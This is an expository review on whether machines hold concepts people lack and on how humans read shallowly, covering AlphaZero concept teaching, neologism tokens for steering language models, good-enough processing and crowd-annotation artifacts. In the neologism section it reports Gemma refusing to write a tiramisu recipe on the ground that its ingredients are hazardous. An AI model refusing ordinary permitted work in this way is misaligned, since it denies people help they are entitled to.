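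The conjecture would probably gain support if someone found a concept that no person has, showed that a model uses it, and taught it to people who could then do something new. Each success would remove one candidate for an alien concept, though it would be little evidence about the concepts nobody had tried to teach.

Evidence against it is harder to get, because if people repeatedly failed to learn a concept that clearly mattered to a model, a defender could blame the teaching or ask for more time. The strong form is close to untestable until somebody defines the class and sets a time limit. The weak form is easier to test, because researchers can measure how much of a model's behaviour people can predict with the best available explanations. It would count against the weak form if that share stayed low as methods improved, or fell as models became more capable.

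### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to produce the favourable kind of evidence using chess. Chess suits the purpose because people's long study of it has left a good record of what they know, and because AlphaZero plays better than any person.

They looked for each concept as a direction v in the network's internal vectors, without knowing in advance what it stood for. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, so for any position the search yields a best line of play and several worse ones. If a plan depends on a concept, the concept should be more strongly present along the best line. Let z_t⁺ be the network's vector for the position at step t of the best line, and z_t⁻ the vector at the same step of a worse line. The researchers then solved

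minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping that sum small leaves most entries at zero, which strips out irrelevant information. (Something must also rule out v = 0, which satisfies the inequalities trivially.) For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

They applied this to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because those positions were likely to involve things AlphaZero had learned late. They then filtered the results twice.

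The researchers filtered the candidate concepts for teachability by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20 percent of the positions exemplifying it, trained that version on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. Students improved more when trained on the concept's positions than on random ones. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

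To filter for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining v from the main directions in human games, uᵢʰ, and from those in AlphaZero's games, uᵢᵃ:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The novelty score is positive when a concept can be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. A concept had to score above zero for every number of directions the researchers used in the reconstruction, and 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts failed. Because the score depends on the games people have played, an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could be counted as new.

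Four grandmasters who have held world championship titles then each worked on three or four concepts. They solved about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
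|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, rather than about seven times.

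One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better in the long run, even though the detour seems to waste a move. Strong players know every part of this plan, but the combination was new, as was playing it in a position where the usual principles advise against it.

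Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right, since four people is a tiny sample and puzzles vary in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange moves, and looked harder for them. The researchers think top players are less prone to this because they search for non-obvious ideas anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in randomly chosen positions would have helped to settle whether this happened. The study made that comparison only for the neural-network students.

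The result supports the view that M − H contains things people can learn. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of alien concepts, because the researchers kept only the concepts that an earlier AlphaZero could learn quickly. The discarded 97.6 percent probably included a lot of noise and familiar ideas, but it would also have included any alien concepts AlphaZero has.

The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody found a good name for what they had learned. The researchers described one concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and admitted that labels like this oversimplify. For another, they were unsure exactly what its examples had in common. A human concept is something a person can both use and talk about, so a player who can only use one meets just half of that requirement.

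### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words, or neologisms, for concepts that people and models don't share. Some words would be used to convey human concepts to a model, and others to convey machine concepts to people. Chess players coined "fork" and "pin" because describing those patterns each time would be tedious. A successful word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be reusable, and speakers can combine it with the words they already have.

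A language model looks up a vector for each token. The researchers add a new token, w, and give it a starting vector, which may be random or copied from an existing word. They then use w in ordinary prompts. For the length word, they replaced "ensure" with w in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". Each prompt came with a chosen response that met the limit and a rejected one that didn't.

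Training adjusts the vector of w until the model favours the chosen responses. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write out a loss function that later work uses. Let r(y) be the logarithm of a response's probability under the current model minus its logarithm under the original one. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one,

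loss = −log σ(β[r(y_c) − r(y_r)]) − log σ(β r(y_c))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The left-hand term falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. The right-hand term falls as the chosen response becomes more probable in absolute terms, so training can't succeed just by making the rejected response worse.

The error signal passes back through the entire network, but only the new vector changes. In the model that Park and colleagues used, this vector makes up 4,096 of about seven billion numbers. When w is not in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

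Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried three new words on Google's Gemma model. In their test, none of Gemma's responses met the requested length without the length word, and many did with it. They trained the diversity word on pairs of answers to a question, with a new answer marked as chosen and the previous one as rejected. They then had Gemma guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. Without the diversity word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had found the number only about 20 percent of the time. Guessing uniformly at random would find it 69 percent of the time within ten guesses. Gemma's guesses were much more varied with the word.

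Both of those words carry human concepts to the model, so they don't test whether people can learn anything from M − H. The quality word, good_M, carries a concept from the model to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them itself. The researchers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When they asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for an "extremely not good_M" recipe, it refused on the ground that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. Gemma often scored refusals lowest. On average, it gave its "extremely good_M" responses 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good_M" responses 3.2.

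The researchers learned a modest amount about Gemma's standards, and they could state it in ordinary English. They didn't report how well the plain word "good" would have done in the same prompts.

### Asking the model what the word means

A new word lets people refer to a concept without telling them what the concept is. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found that the model can sometimes explain what such a word means. They trained words for seven kinds of response, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, using examples but no definitions, and then asked the model to describe each word. For the word that produces wrong answers, one of its descriptions was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

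Such a description could be made up, so they tested it by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each prompt closed. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap, and long descriptions, which another model compiled from the answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 percent. The most common one-word synonym closed only 25 percent.

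Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produces single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" makes no sense to a person, but it cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A description can therefore pass a check of its effect on a model and still mislead the person who reads it.

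New words don't always combine well, though easy combination is a large part of their appeal. Park and colleagues separately trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. Using both in one prompt reduced the share of the gap closed from 95.5 to 84.5 percent for shortness and from 69.2 to 23.4 percent for suitability. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained three words jointly. Using all three at once worked better than showing the model examples, though the scores were only 0.48 and 0.39 out of 1.

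*Concept Tokens* (2026) learns a new word's vector from definitions instead of examples of behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the part of the model that produces the word, so that the model can write it as well as read it, which a shared language would require. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues blocked their model from writing its new words. Park and colleagues did not, and their model sometimes produced words such as "poornessily" when asked about the children's word. They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had not been trained enough to produce.

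### Will larger models close the gap?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close on its own. The opposing argument is that models that could once barely write a paragraph now write poems and programs, so the set of concepts they share with people (M ∩ H) has clearly grown, and more scale should close the gap. They reply that people will probably never be able to reason about adversarial examples, and that machines that surpass people will widen the gap, since "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't".

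Little evidence supports the prediction that scale will close the gap between models' concepts and people's. BERT-large, a relatively small model, matched human categories well, so a larger model isn't necessarily closer to people.

The reply isn't conclusive either. A machine can surpass people by calculating more with the same concepts. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one possible source of superhuman ability, along with new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge and knowledge that people lack. Only the last clearly requires new concepts. AlphaZero is also a favourable case for finding them, because it learned without human games, whereas language models learn from what people wrote. A gap in ability is therefore weak evidence of the size of M − H in a language model.

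### Are existing words enough?

Another objection is that people already have all the words they need and can simply use a longer description for a machine concept that has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, but reply that long descriptions are a poor substitute for words. Without the word "house", people could still describe houses, but they would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. The concession matters because if people can follow a description of every machine concept, there are no alien concepts.

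The experiments support the objection more than their averages suggest. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested seven concepts, and on four of them long descriptions did at least as well as the new word. The new words averaged 92 percent and the descriptions 83, but most of that difference comes from one concept, frequent use of the word "like", where the new word closed 103 percent of the gap and the description 32 percent. Without that concept, the averages are about 90 percent for the words and 92 for the descriptions. The concept is also easy to express in English, as "Use the word 'like' a lot", but the model's description of itself missed it.

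Park and colleagues compared their new words with the plain English instructions used to generate the training examples. For short answers, the instruction closed 94.8 percent of the gap and the new word closed 95.5 percent. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7 percent and the new word closed 69.2 percent.

But nearly all the concepts in these tests came from people, who had described them in English to create the training examples, so it would be strange if English failed to express them. A fair test needs a concept that models have and people lack (M − H). Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closest. They trained a new word to make a model produce responses that are more probable under Gemini, a stronger model, than the usual response. No everyday word covers that property. The new word succeeded 67 percent of the time, against 28 percent when they put examples in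 the prompt instead. They didn't test a description in English.

A more general test starts from the model's internal vectors. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, in which one network puts an internal vector into words and another tries to rebuild the vector from the words alone. Whatever the second network fails to rebuild is information missing from the description. If ordinary descriptions allowed nearly perfect rebuilding, and people understood them too, that would strongly support the view that existing words suffice. The test needs human readers because, as "lack" shows, two models can agree on a use of a word that no person shares.

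In 2026, mathematicians had to make sense of a model's discovery for themselves. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, a condition that makes the map reversible near every point. In July, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample that came out of work by the AI model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and the mathematician Terence Tao soon published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They showed that some simple properties account for which terms appear in the polynomials, but they could not explain the coefficients.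 Work like this can bring a result into H, but even a complete human account of why a proof or counterexample is correct would not show which concepts the model used to find it.

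## Whether people rely on surface regularities when they read

Psychologists have found that readers often understand a sentence only in part, but comparisons between models and people usually assume that the people understood what they read. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, proposed that people build only as much of a sentence's structure as the task needs, an idea known as good-enough processing. This challenged the traditional view that people work out a complete and accurate structure for every sentence.

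*Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024), a review of the research that followed, divides the proposal into three claims: people leave ambiguities unresolved, use quick rules instead of a full grammatical analysis, and analyse a sentence deeply only when the task requires it. The quick rules rely on regularities in text. In English, for example, the first noun in a sentence usually names whoever performed the action. A reader who relies on this will mostly be right but will occasionally get the meaning backwards.

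### When such reliance is spurious

Almost any rule about language has exceptions, so under a strict definition nearly every quick rule relies on a spurious correlation. The term "spurious" is only useful with a specified target, which is what the reader is trying to find out, and a specified population of texts. If the target is the writer's opinion, "superb" is a good sign of praise in film reviews but a poor one in a collection of sarcastic posts.

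Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, similarly argue that the makers of language benchmarks seldom define which texts a model's test score applies to, whereas a clinical trial has to define which patients its conclusions apply to. Elangovan and colleagues also accept that relying on surface patterns can be reasonable for some tasks.

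The same test works for people. Their reliance on a regularity deserves the word "spurious" if the regularity often fails for their target in the texts they are actually dealing with. If it mostly holds there, they are taking a shortcut, and whether that is sensible depends on the costs. Suppose the quick rule is right with probability a and careful reading with probability b, a mistake costs L, and careful reading takes extra effort c. The quick rule is the better choice when

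(b − a) · L < c

If good-enough reading is right for 97% of sentences and careful reading for 99%, careful reading prevents two mistakes per hundred sentences. That is worth the effort for a contract but probably not for a friend's holiday news. Ferreira and Patson (2007) compare good-enough reading to "fast and frugal" heuristics, simple rules that psychologists have described people using to save effort when making decisions.

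Laboratory error rates can't be used for *a* in this formula, because researchers choose sentences on which the quick rules fail. Their results show what happens when a rule fails but provide little evidence of how often rules fail.

### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers to parse it one way until a later word rules that out. In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", most readers first take "the baby" as the object of "dressed". But "the baby" has to be the subject of "played", which leaves "dressed" without an object, so the sentence means that Anna dressed herself. Researchers had generally assumed that readers either fully correct their first reading or fail to understand the sentence.

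In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) tested whether readers who first misread a sentence might correct only part of the mistake. In most of their experiments, students read each sentence at their own pace, then answered a yes/no question without looking back. After "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", 28.6 percent wrongly answered yes to "Did Bill hunt the deer?" When the sentence gave Bill something else to hunt ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"), only 10.7 percent did.

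Readers made more errors when they had held the wrong analysis for longer and when that analysis made more sense. Adding "that was brown and graceful" after "the deer" raised the error rate from 28.6 to 43.7 percent. Without the added phrase, the rate was 11.1 percent instead of 28.6 when the deer "paced in the zoo", where nobody would be hunting it.

An obvious objection is that "yes" is a sensible guess. If a man is hunting and the sentence mentions a deer, he is probably hunting the deer, however one analyses the grammar. Christianson and colleagues answered it in two ways. They reversed the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), which permits the same guess but never suggests the wrong analysis. They also used verbs such as "dress" and "bathe", which English speakers understand as reflexive when there is no object. Nobody who has fully understood that Anna dressed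 can conclude that she dressed the baby. In an experiment with 16 students, the rates of wrong "yes" answers were:

| Verb in the "while" clause | Garden-path order | Clauses reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Object optional ("wrote", "hunted") | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| Reflexive without an object ("dressed") | 65.6% | 12.5% |

With verbs like "hunted", about half the readers said yes even when the sentence had no garden path, so much of the error came from guessing what probably happened. With verbs like "dressed", this guessing mostly disappeared, and the garden path raised the share of yes answers by 53 percentage points. Students who answered questions about these sentences wrongly were about as confident (3.38 on average) as those who answered correctly (3.30).

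In another experiment, 62.1 percent of answers to garden-path sentences wrongly said that Harry chewed the steak that fell to the floor, but only 11.7 percent of answers denied that the steak fell. Many readers evidently understood that the steak was the subject of the second verb but kept it as the object of the first, and so believed two things that the sentence can't mean together.

The figure of 65.6 percent overstates how often this would happen in ordinary reading. All the sentences in that experiment had the long insertion ("that was small and cute"), which makes errors more likely, and none of the garden-path versions had a comma after the first verb. The questions may also have led people to the wrong reading. Patson and colleagues (2009) therefore asked people to paraphrase garden-path sentences instead, and the paraphrases also showed partly corrected readings.

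Readers make these errors because a noun straight after a verb like "dressed" is usually its object. Relying on this rule is reasonable in edited English, where it works well because writers normally put a comma after "dressed" when the noun belongs to the next clause. "Bill hunted the deer" is also a fair conclusion about what probably happened in the woods, and is mistaken only as a reading of what the sentence states. But many readers keep the rule's result even after the end of the sentence shows that the rule has failed, and the rule's general reliability doesn't justify that.

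### Implausible passives

"The dog was bitten by the man" has only one grammatical analysis, but people sometimes take it to mean that the dog bit the man. In 2003 Ferreira had people listen to sentences like this and say who did the action or who it was done to. They were less accurate on implausible passives than on plausible ones, but plausibility did not affect their accuracy on active sentences such as "The man bit the dog".

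Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test with 24 of the same sentences and analysed answers from 72 people. For instance, after hearing "The angler was caught by the fish", a participant saw "Catcher = fish?" and pressed yes or no.

| Sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plausible | 88% |
| Implausible | 79% |
| Active | 86% |
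| Passive | 80% |

Both differences came from questions about who did the action. Neither plausibility nor the passive made a reliable difference on questions about who was acted on. People were also wrong on 12 percent of the unrelated filler items, so the task itself probably caused some of the errors.

The researchers say that their results generally replicate the 2003 study. But the effect that made that study famous, that implausibility impairs comprehension of passives more than actives, was not statistically significant in 2010. The later study supports the simpler conclusion that passives are harder than actives and implausible sentences are harder than plausible ones. The discrepancy may be due to how participants were questioned, because those in 2003 answered in their own words.

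After each test sentence, the participants described a drawing. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard, so a passive description suggests they had a passive in mind. They produced more passives after plausible passive sentences, as expected, but also after implausible active ones. The researchers suggest that someone who hears "The fish caught the angler" may reinterpret it to mean that the fish was caught, and then adjust the sentence's structure to fit.

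These errors come from relying on two regularities. The first noun usually names the doer, and sentences usually describe the kind of thing that happens. Both hold in most everyday English, so it is reasonable to use them to work out who did what to whom. The second is weaker in news reports, which may mention an event precisely because it is unusual, so a reader who relies on it there may take a report that a man bit a dog to mean that the dog bit the man. Even on implausible sentences, people were right nearly four times out of five, so they were clearly using the grammar as well.

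### One route to meaning or two

Ferreira explained the errors by proposing that people reach a sentence's meaning by two routes. The algorithmic route works out the full grammatical structure. The heuristic route uses two quick rules. It treats a noun–verb–noun sequence as doer, action and thing acted on, and it prefers the meaning that best fits what the person knows about the world. She needed both rules to model the results, and gave more weight to word order. The algorithmic route must usually determine the final meaning, since people usually understand passives correctly. Shin (2024), in *Good-enough processing, home language proficiency, cognitive skills, and task effects*, describes the two routes as running at the same time, with the heuristic one sometimes producing a meaning first.

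Unfamiliarity alone can't explain why passives are difficult. "It was the dog that bit the man" has a rare structure but names the doer first, and people understood such sentences as well as ordinary active ones. Sentences like "It was the man the dog bit", which name the doer second, were harder.

Koornneef and Reuland (2016), in *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage*, doubt that the heuristic route is needed. If a tired or hurried listener misses the small grammatical parts of "The boy is pushed by the girl" ("is", "-ed" and "by"), only "boy", "push" and "girl" are left, and ordinary grammar makes the boy the one who pushes. On this account, the listener applies the normal rules to an incomplete sentence. Koornneef and Reuland also object to the name, because a meaning with the roles reversed "is not good at all".

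This is a simple explanation of the word-order errors. It accounts less well for the effect of plausibility, because someone who misses small words should miss them as often in likely sentences as in unlikely ones. Missing them would matter less in a likely sentence only if the listener used knowledge of the world to work out the meaning, which brings back something like Ferreira's second rule. Either way, the listener has relied on only part of the evidence in the sentence.

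Koornneef and Reuland also question whether shallow reading saves effort. Citing studies of pronouns, they argue that linking "himself" or "he" to the right person takes less effort when grammar determines the link than when the reader has to use general knowledge, and that readers prefer the grammatical link when both are available. If so, the extra effort c is sometimes zero or negative, and a shortcut then has no advantage.

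### What twenty years of follow-up found

By November 2022, 531 works had cited the 2002 paper, but Frances found only 21 that directly tested its claims on healthy adults. Frances kept only studies that cited the paper in both the introduction and the discussion, so may have missed some. Frances judges the evidence strongest for unresolved ambiguity and effects of the task, and most mixed for quick rules, apart from the word-order rule.

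A 2008 study by Swets and colleagues supports both of the stronger claims. People read sentences about "the maid of the princess who scratched herself", where either woman could have done the scratching. When they expected only superficial questions, they read these sentences faster than unambiguous ones. The advantage disappeared when they expected questions about the scratching. They apparently left the ambiguity unresolved until they had a reason to resolve it. Doing so doesn't rely on any regularity, and it does no harm if nobody asks who did the scratching.

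Attention has a similar effect. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004) showed people a short text twice and asked them to spot any changed word. A change from "cider" to "beer" was easy to miss when the sentence emphasised something else, as in "It was Jamie who really liked the cider". A change from "cider" to "music" was easier to notice when the sentence emphasised the drink. The readers had kept the gist, which is enough to understand what happened at the party, but had lost some of the detail they would need to know what to serve Jamie.

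Wang, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing*, found the same for grammar. They recorded the brain activity of 24 Dutch speakers, looking for the P600, a response that starts about half a second after a word and often follows a grammatical error. Each participant read a question and then an answer containing an error equivalent to "the guests orders a taxi". The error produced a P600 if the question was who ordered the taxi, but not if the question was when people ordered it. A more obvious error, equivalent to "the angry rather guests", produced the response in both cases. Missing the subtle error does no harm to someone who wants the information, because the message is the same with or without it, but a proofreader needs to catch it.

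People's knowledge of the world can override the literal meaning of a sentence, even when they study it closely. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that every head injury, however trivial, may be ignored. Most people take it to mean that no head injury should be ignored, which is what the writer intended. In experiments with German speakers, Paape and colleagues found that susceptibility to this illusion depended on world knowledge but not on working memory capacity.

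Researchers disagree about where the errors come from. Chromý found that readers of Czech garden-path sentences gave more wrong answers about the initial misreading, but also more wrong answers that no analysis of the sentence had ever supported. He concluded that such sentences are simply hard. Qian and colleagues measured the P600 at the point where English readers had to revise their analysis. It was as large before wrong answers as before right ones, so the readers who answered wrongly had apparently tried to revise. The likelihood of the event described by the misreading did predict errors.

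Bader and Meng place the error even later. They asked German speakers whether a sentence was plausible and who did what in it. Some people got the roles wrong just after correctly judging the sentence's plausibility, which should require knowing the roles. Bader and Meng suggest that people understand the sentence at first, then lose or confuse the roles when they have to retrieve them.

Frances concludes that good-enough processing is "too vague to be falsifiable" and is more a guiding principle than a theory. Chromý presented his result as evidence against lingering misreadings, but the idea is flexible enough for Frances to suggest that the result could equally show readers treating an unambiguous sentence as ambiguous. Because the idea could accommodate either outcome, neither would support it much.

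The evidence still shows that people's answers about a sentence depend on word order, plausibility, emphasis and the question they expect, even when the grammar allows only one meaning. Psychologists care a good deal whether people misread the sentence or misremember it. The distinction matters less to researchers who collect labels and reasons from people, because their data are the answers.

### Patterns that crowd workers leave in data

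Many of those answers come from crowd workers, whom researchers pay online for each small task. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, that crowd workers had helped to write. The task in natural language inference is to read one sentence, the premise, and decide from it whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Workers saw a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

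One premise described a woman on a loading dock who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. In paraphrase, its three hypotheses were:

| Label | Hypothesis | How it departs from the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The dock has three or more people on it. | Leaves out who they are |
| Neutral | She sells the sticks to support her family. | Adds a purpose |
| Contradiction | She isn't accepting payment for the sticks. | Adds a negation |

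Labeling a hypothesis should require seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and word pairs. It got 67.0 percent right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would get 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9 and 52.3 percent, where the same baseline would get about 35 percent.

To find the clues, they scored how strongly each word goes with each label:

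PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information measures how strongly a word is associated with a label. It is zero if the two occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. "Nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts a caption about almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, and added causes or purposes with neutral. Length was also associated with the label. Half the hypotheses of 12 or more tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

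The workers may have learned some of these habits from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailment "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral hypothesis in which puppies run "to catch a stick". The words "animals" and "outdoors" resemble top clues for entailment, and a purpose clause is a typical sign of a neutral hypothesis.

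Almost everywhere outside these datasets, the word "nobody" in a hypothesis is a spurious sign that it contradicts its premise, since a sentence with "nobody" contradicts some premises and follows from others. But this doesn't show that the workers relied on a spurious regularity. Negating a caption is a valid way to contradict it, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that the patterns do not make any particular example incorrect. The problem is in the combined dataset, where "nobody" became linked to contradiction because thousands of workers used the same few valid methods. The study is evidence about how people write under time pressure, and only indirectly about how they read.

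Models trained on the data learned these clues. The best of three leading models was right on 93.4 percent of the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and on 72.7 percent of the rest. Deleting the easy items would not necessarily help. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue to those labels instead.

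### Annotators who take shortcuts

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowd workers to read short Wikipedia passages and write difficult multiple-choice questions about them. They collected 1,225 questions and recorded keystrokes and working times, whereas Gururangan and colleagues had inferred their workers' habits from the finished text.

Malaviya and colleagues then looked for signs of low effort. Some workers spent little time or wrote very short questions. Others often put the correct answer first among the options, took it from the first or last sentence of the passage, copied phrases from the passage, or reused the same wording across questions. No single sign proves that someone took a shortcut, since a fast worker may just be good at the task. So they also gave the workers cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.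 Among the 49 who took them, the signs correlated moderately with the scores, and a combined measure correlated most strongly.

The workers who showed the most signs of low-effort shortcuts tended to write questions that even deliberately handicapped models could answer, such as one that never saw the passage and one that saw only its first and last sentences. Their questions were also less often valid, and more often needed only word matching instead of inference across several sentences.

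Models trained on questions written by shortcut-takers did slightly worse on other people's questions. With training sets of equal size, a model trained on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on the combined measure got 83.4 percent of the remaining questions right, while models trained on questions from randomly chosen workers averaged 86.9 percent. The gap was also a little over three points for most of the individual signs of shortcut-taking, but it was under one point for putting the answer first and slightly reversed for reused wording. These gaps are small, and each result for the shortcut-takers comes from a single split of the data.

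The study also reports that few workers avoid heuristics entirely, because 68 percent of workers were in the top quarter on at least one of six signs of heuristic use. This is weak evidence, because each sign has a top quarter however careful the workers are. If the six signs were unrelated, about 82 percent of workers would be in the top quarter on at least one by chance.

Whether these shortcuts were reasonable depends on the goal. Taking the answer from the opening sentence is a quick way to write a question that has an answer, but the workers were told to write challenging questions, and this method often fails to produce them. Malaviya and colleagues note that heuristics can also lead to accurate judgments, and one of their own checks suggests that a shortcut can work well for a reader. One of the researchers saw each passage for only 30 seconds and answered 79.8 percent of the questions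 correctly, while the handicapped models scored between 42 and 59 percent. Skimming is a sensible way to learn roughly what a passage contains, but checking that a question about it is sound takes more careful reading.

### Misleading cues in judgments of text

People also use surface cues when their task is to judge a text instead of understanding it. In an experiment by Newman and colleagues that Frances describes, English speakers judged whether sentences were acceptable. They missed the grammatical error more often in "The bellman serve the traveler and carried the bags to the room" than in a sentence whose words were largely unrelated. The bellman sentence seems right because bellmen do serve travellers. This cue works in published text, where sentences that make sense are mostly grammatical too, but it is spurious for someone checking sentences into which errors have been planted.

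Words that suit the topic can also hide an error of meaning. In an experiment by Sanford and colleagues, which Frances also describes, English speakers had to spot wrong words in sentences. They easily caught the error when a record shop wanted to sell more "letters", but had more trouble when a trial ended with a ten-year sentence for the "victim". "Letters" produced the brain response that normally follows a word that doesn't fit, but "victim" did not. In ordinary reports, a word that suits the topic is nearly always the right one, so relying on fit is reasonable. But fit is a spurious cue for someone checking whether a reporter has confused the victim with the culprit, because both words suit a trial equally well.

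An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Malaviya and colleagues cite, provides a clearer case. It asked people whether more English words begin with K or have K as their third letter. More than 70 percent chose the first answer, which is wrong, because words that begin with K come to mind more easily. The target was how common the words are, and the population was English vocabulary. Ease of recall is misleading there because it depends on the letter's position in the word, so reliance on it can fairly be called spurious.

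The same test applies to people who guess whether a person or a language model wrote a text, or who rate a model's answers. A chatty tone is a spurious sign of a human author if language models write that way just as often. Length and confidence are spurious signs of accuracy if long or confident answers are wrong as often as other answers. Any of these cues can become spurious, or stop being spurious, when the models change, because the texts being judged change too.

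## How model processing of text compares with human reading

People and models may both use shortcuts, but not necessarily the same ones, even when they give the same answer. Researchers have therefore compared the time people spend on each word with the probability a model assigns to it, and people's gaze with a model's attention weights. They have also compared the mistakes people and models make on sentences designed so that a particular shortcut fails.

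### Surprisal and reading time

People read predictable words faster. Psychologists traditionally measured predictability by asking people to continue an unfinished sentence and counting how many gave each word. This works badly for unlikely words. Hardly anyone would continue "I purchased a" with "cassowary". Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that comparing the predictability of two such words would take many millions of participants.

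A language model gives a probability for every possible next word. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. If a model gives "banana" a probability of 1/64 after "I purchased a", and "cassowary" 1/65,536, their surprisals are 6 and 16 bits. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. If each bit added 3 milliseconds of reading time (an invented figure), "cassowary" would take 30 milliseconds longer to read than "banana".

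"Cassowary" is also longer and rarer than "banana", which slows readers anyway. Researchers therefore predict reading times twice, once from baseline features of this kind and once with surprisal added, and measure the improvement:

ΔLL = LL(baseline + surprisal) − LL(baseline)

LL is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the predicted reading times are closer to the real ones. The real times come from eye trackers or from self-paced reading, in which each key press reveals the next word.

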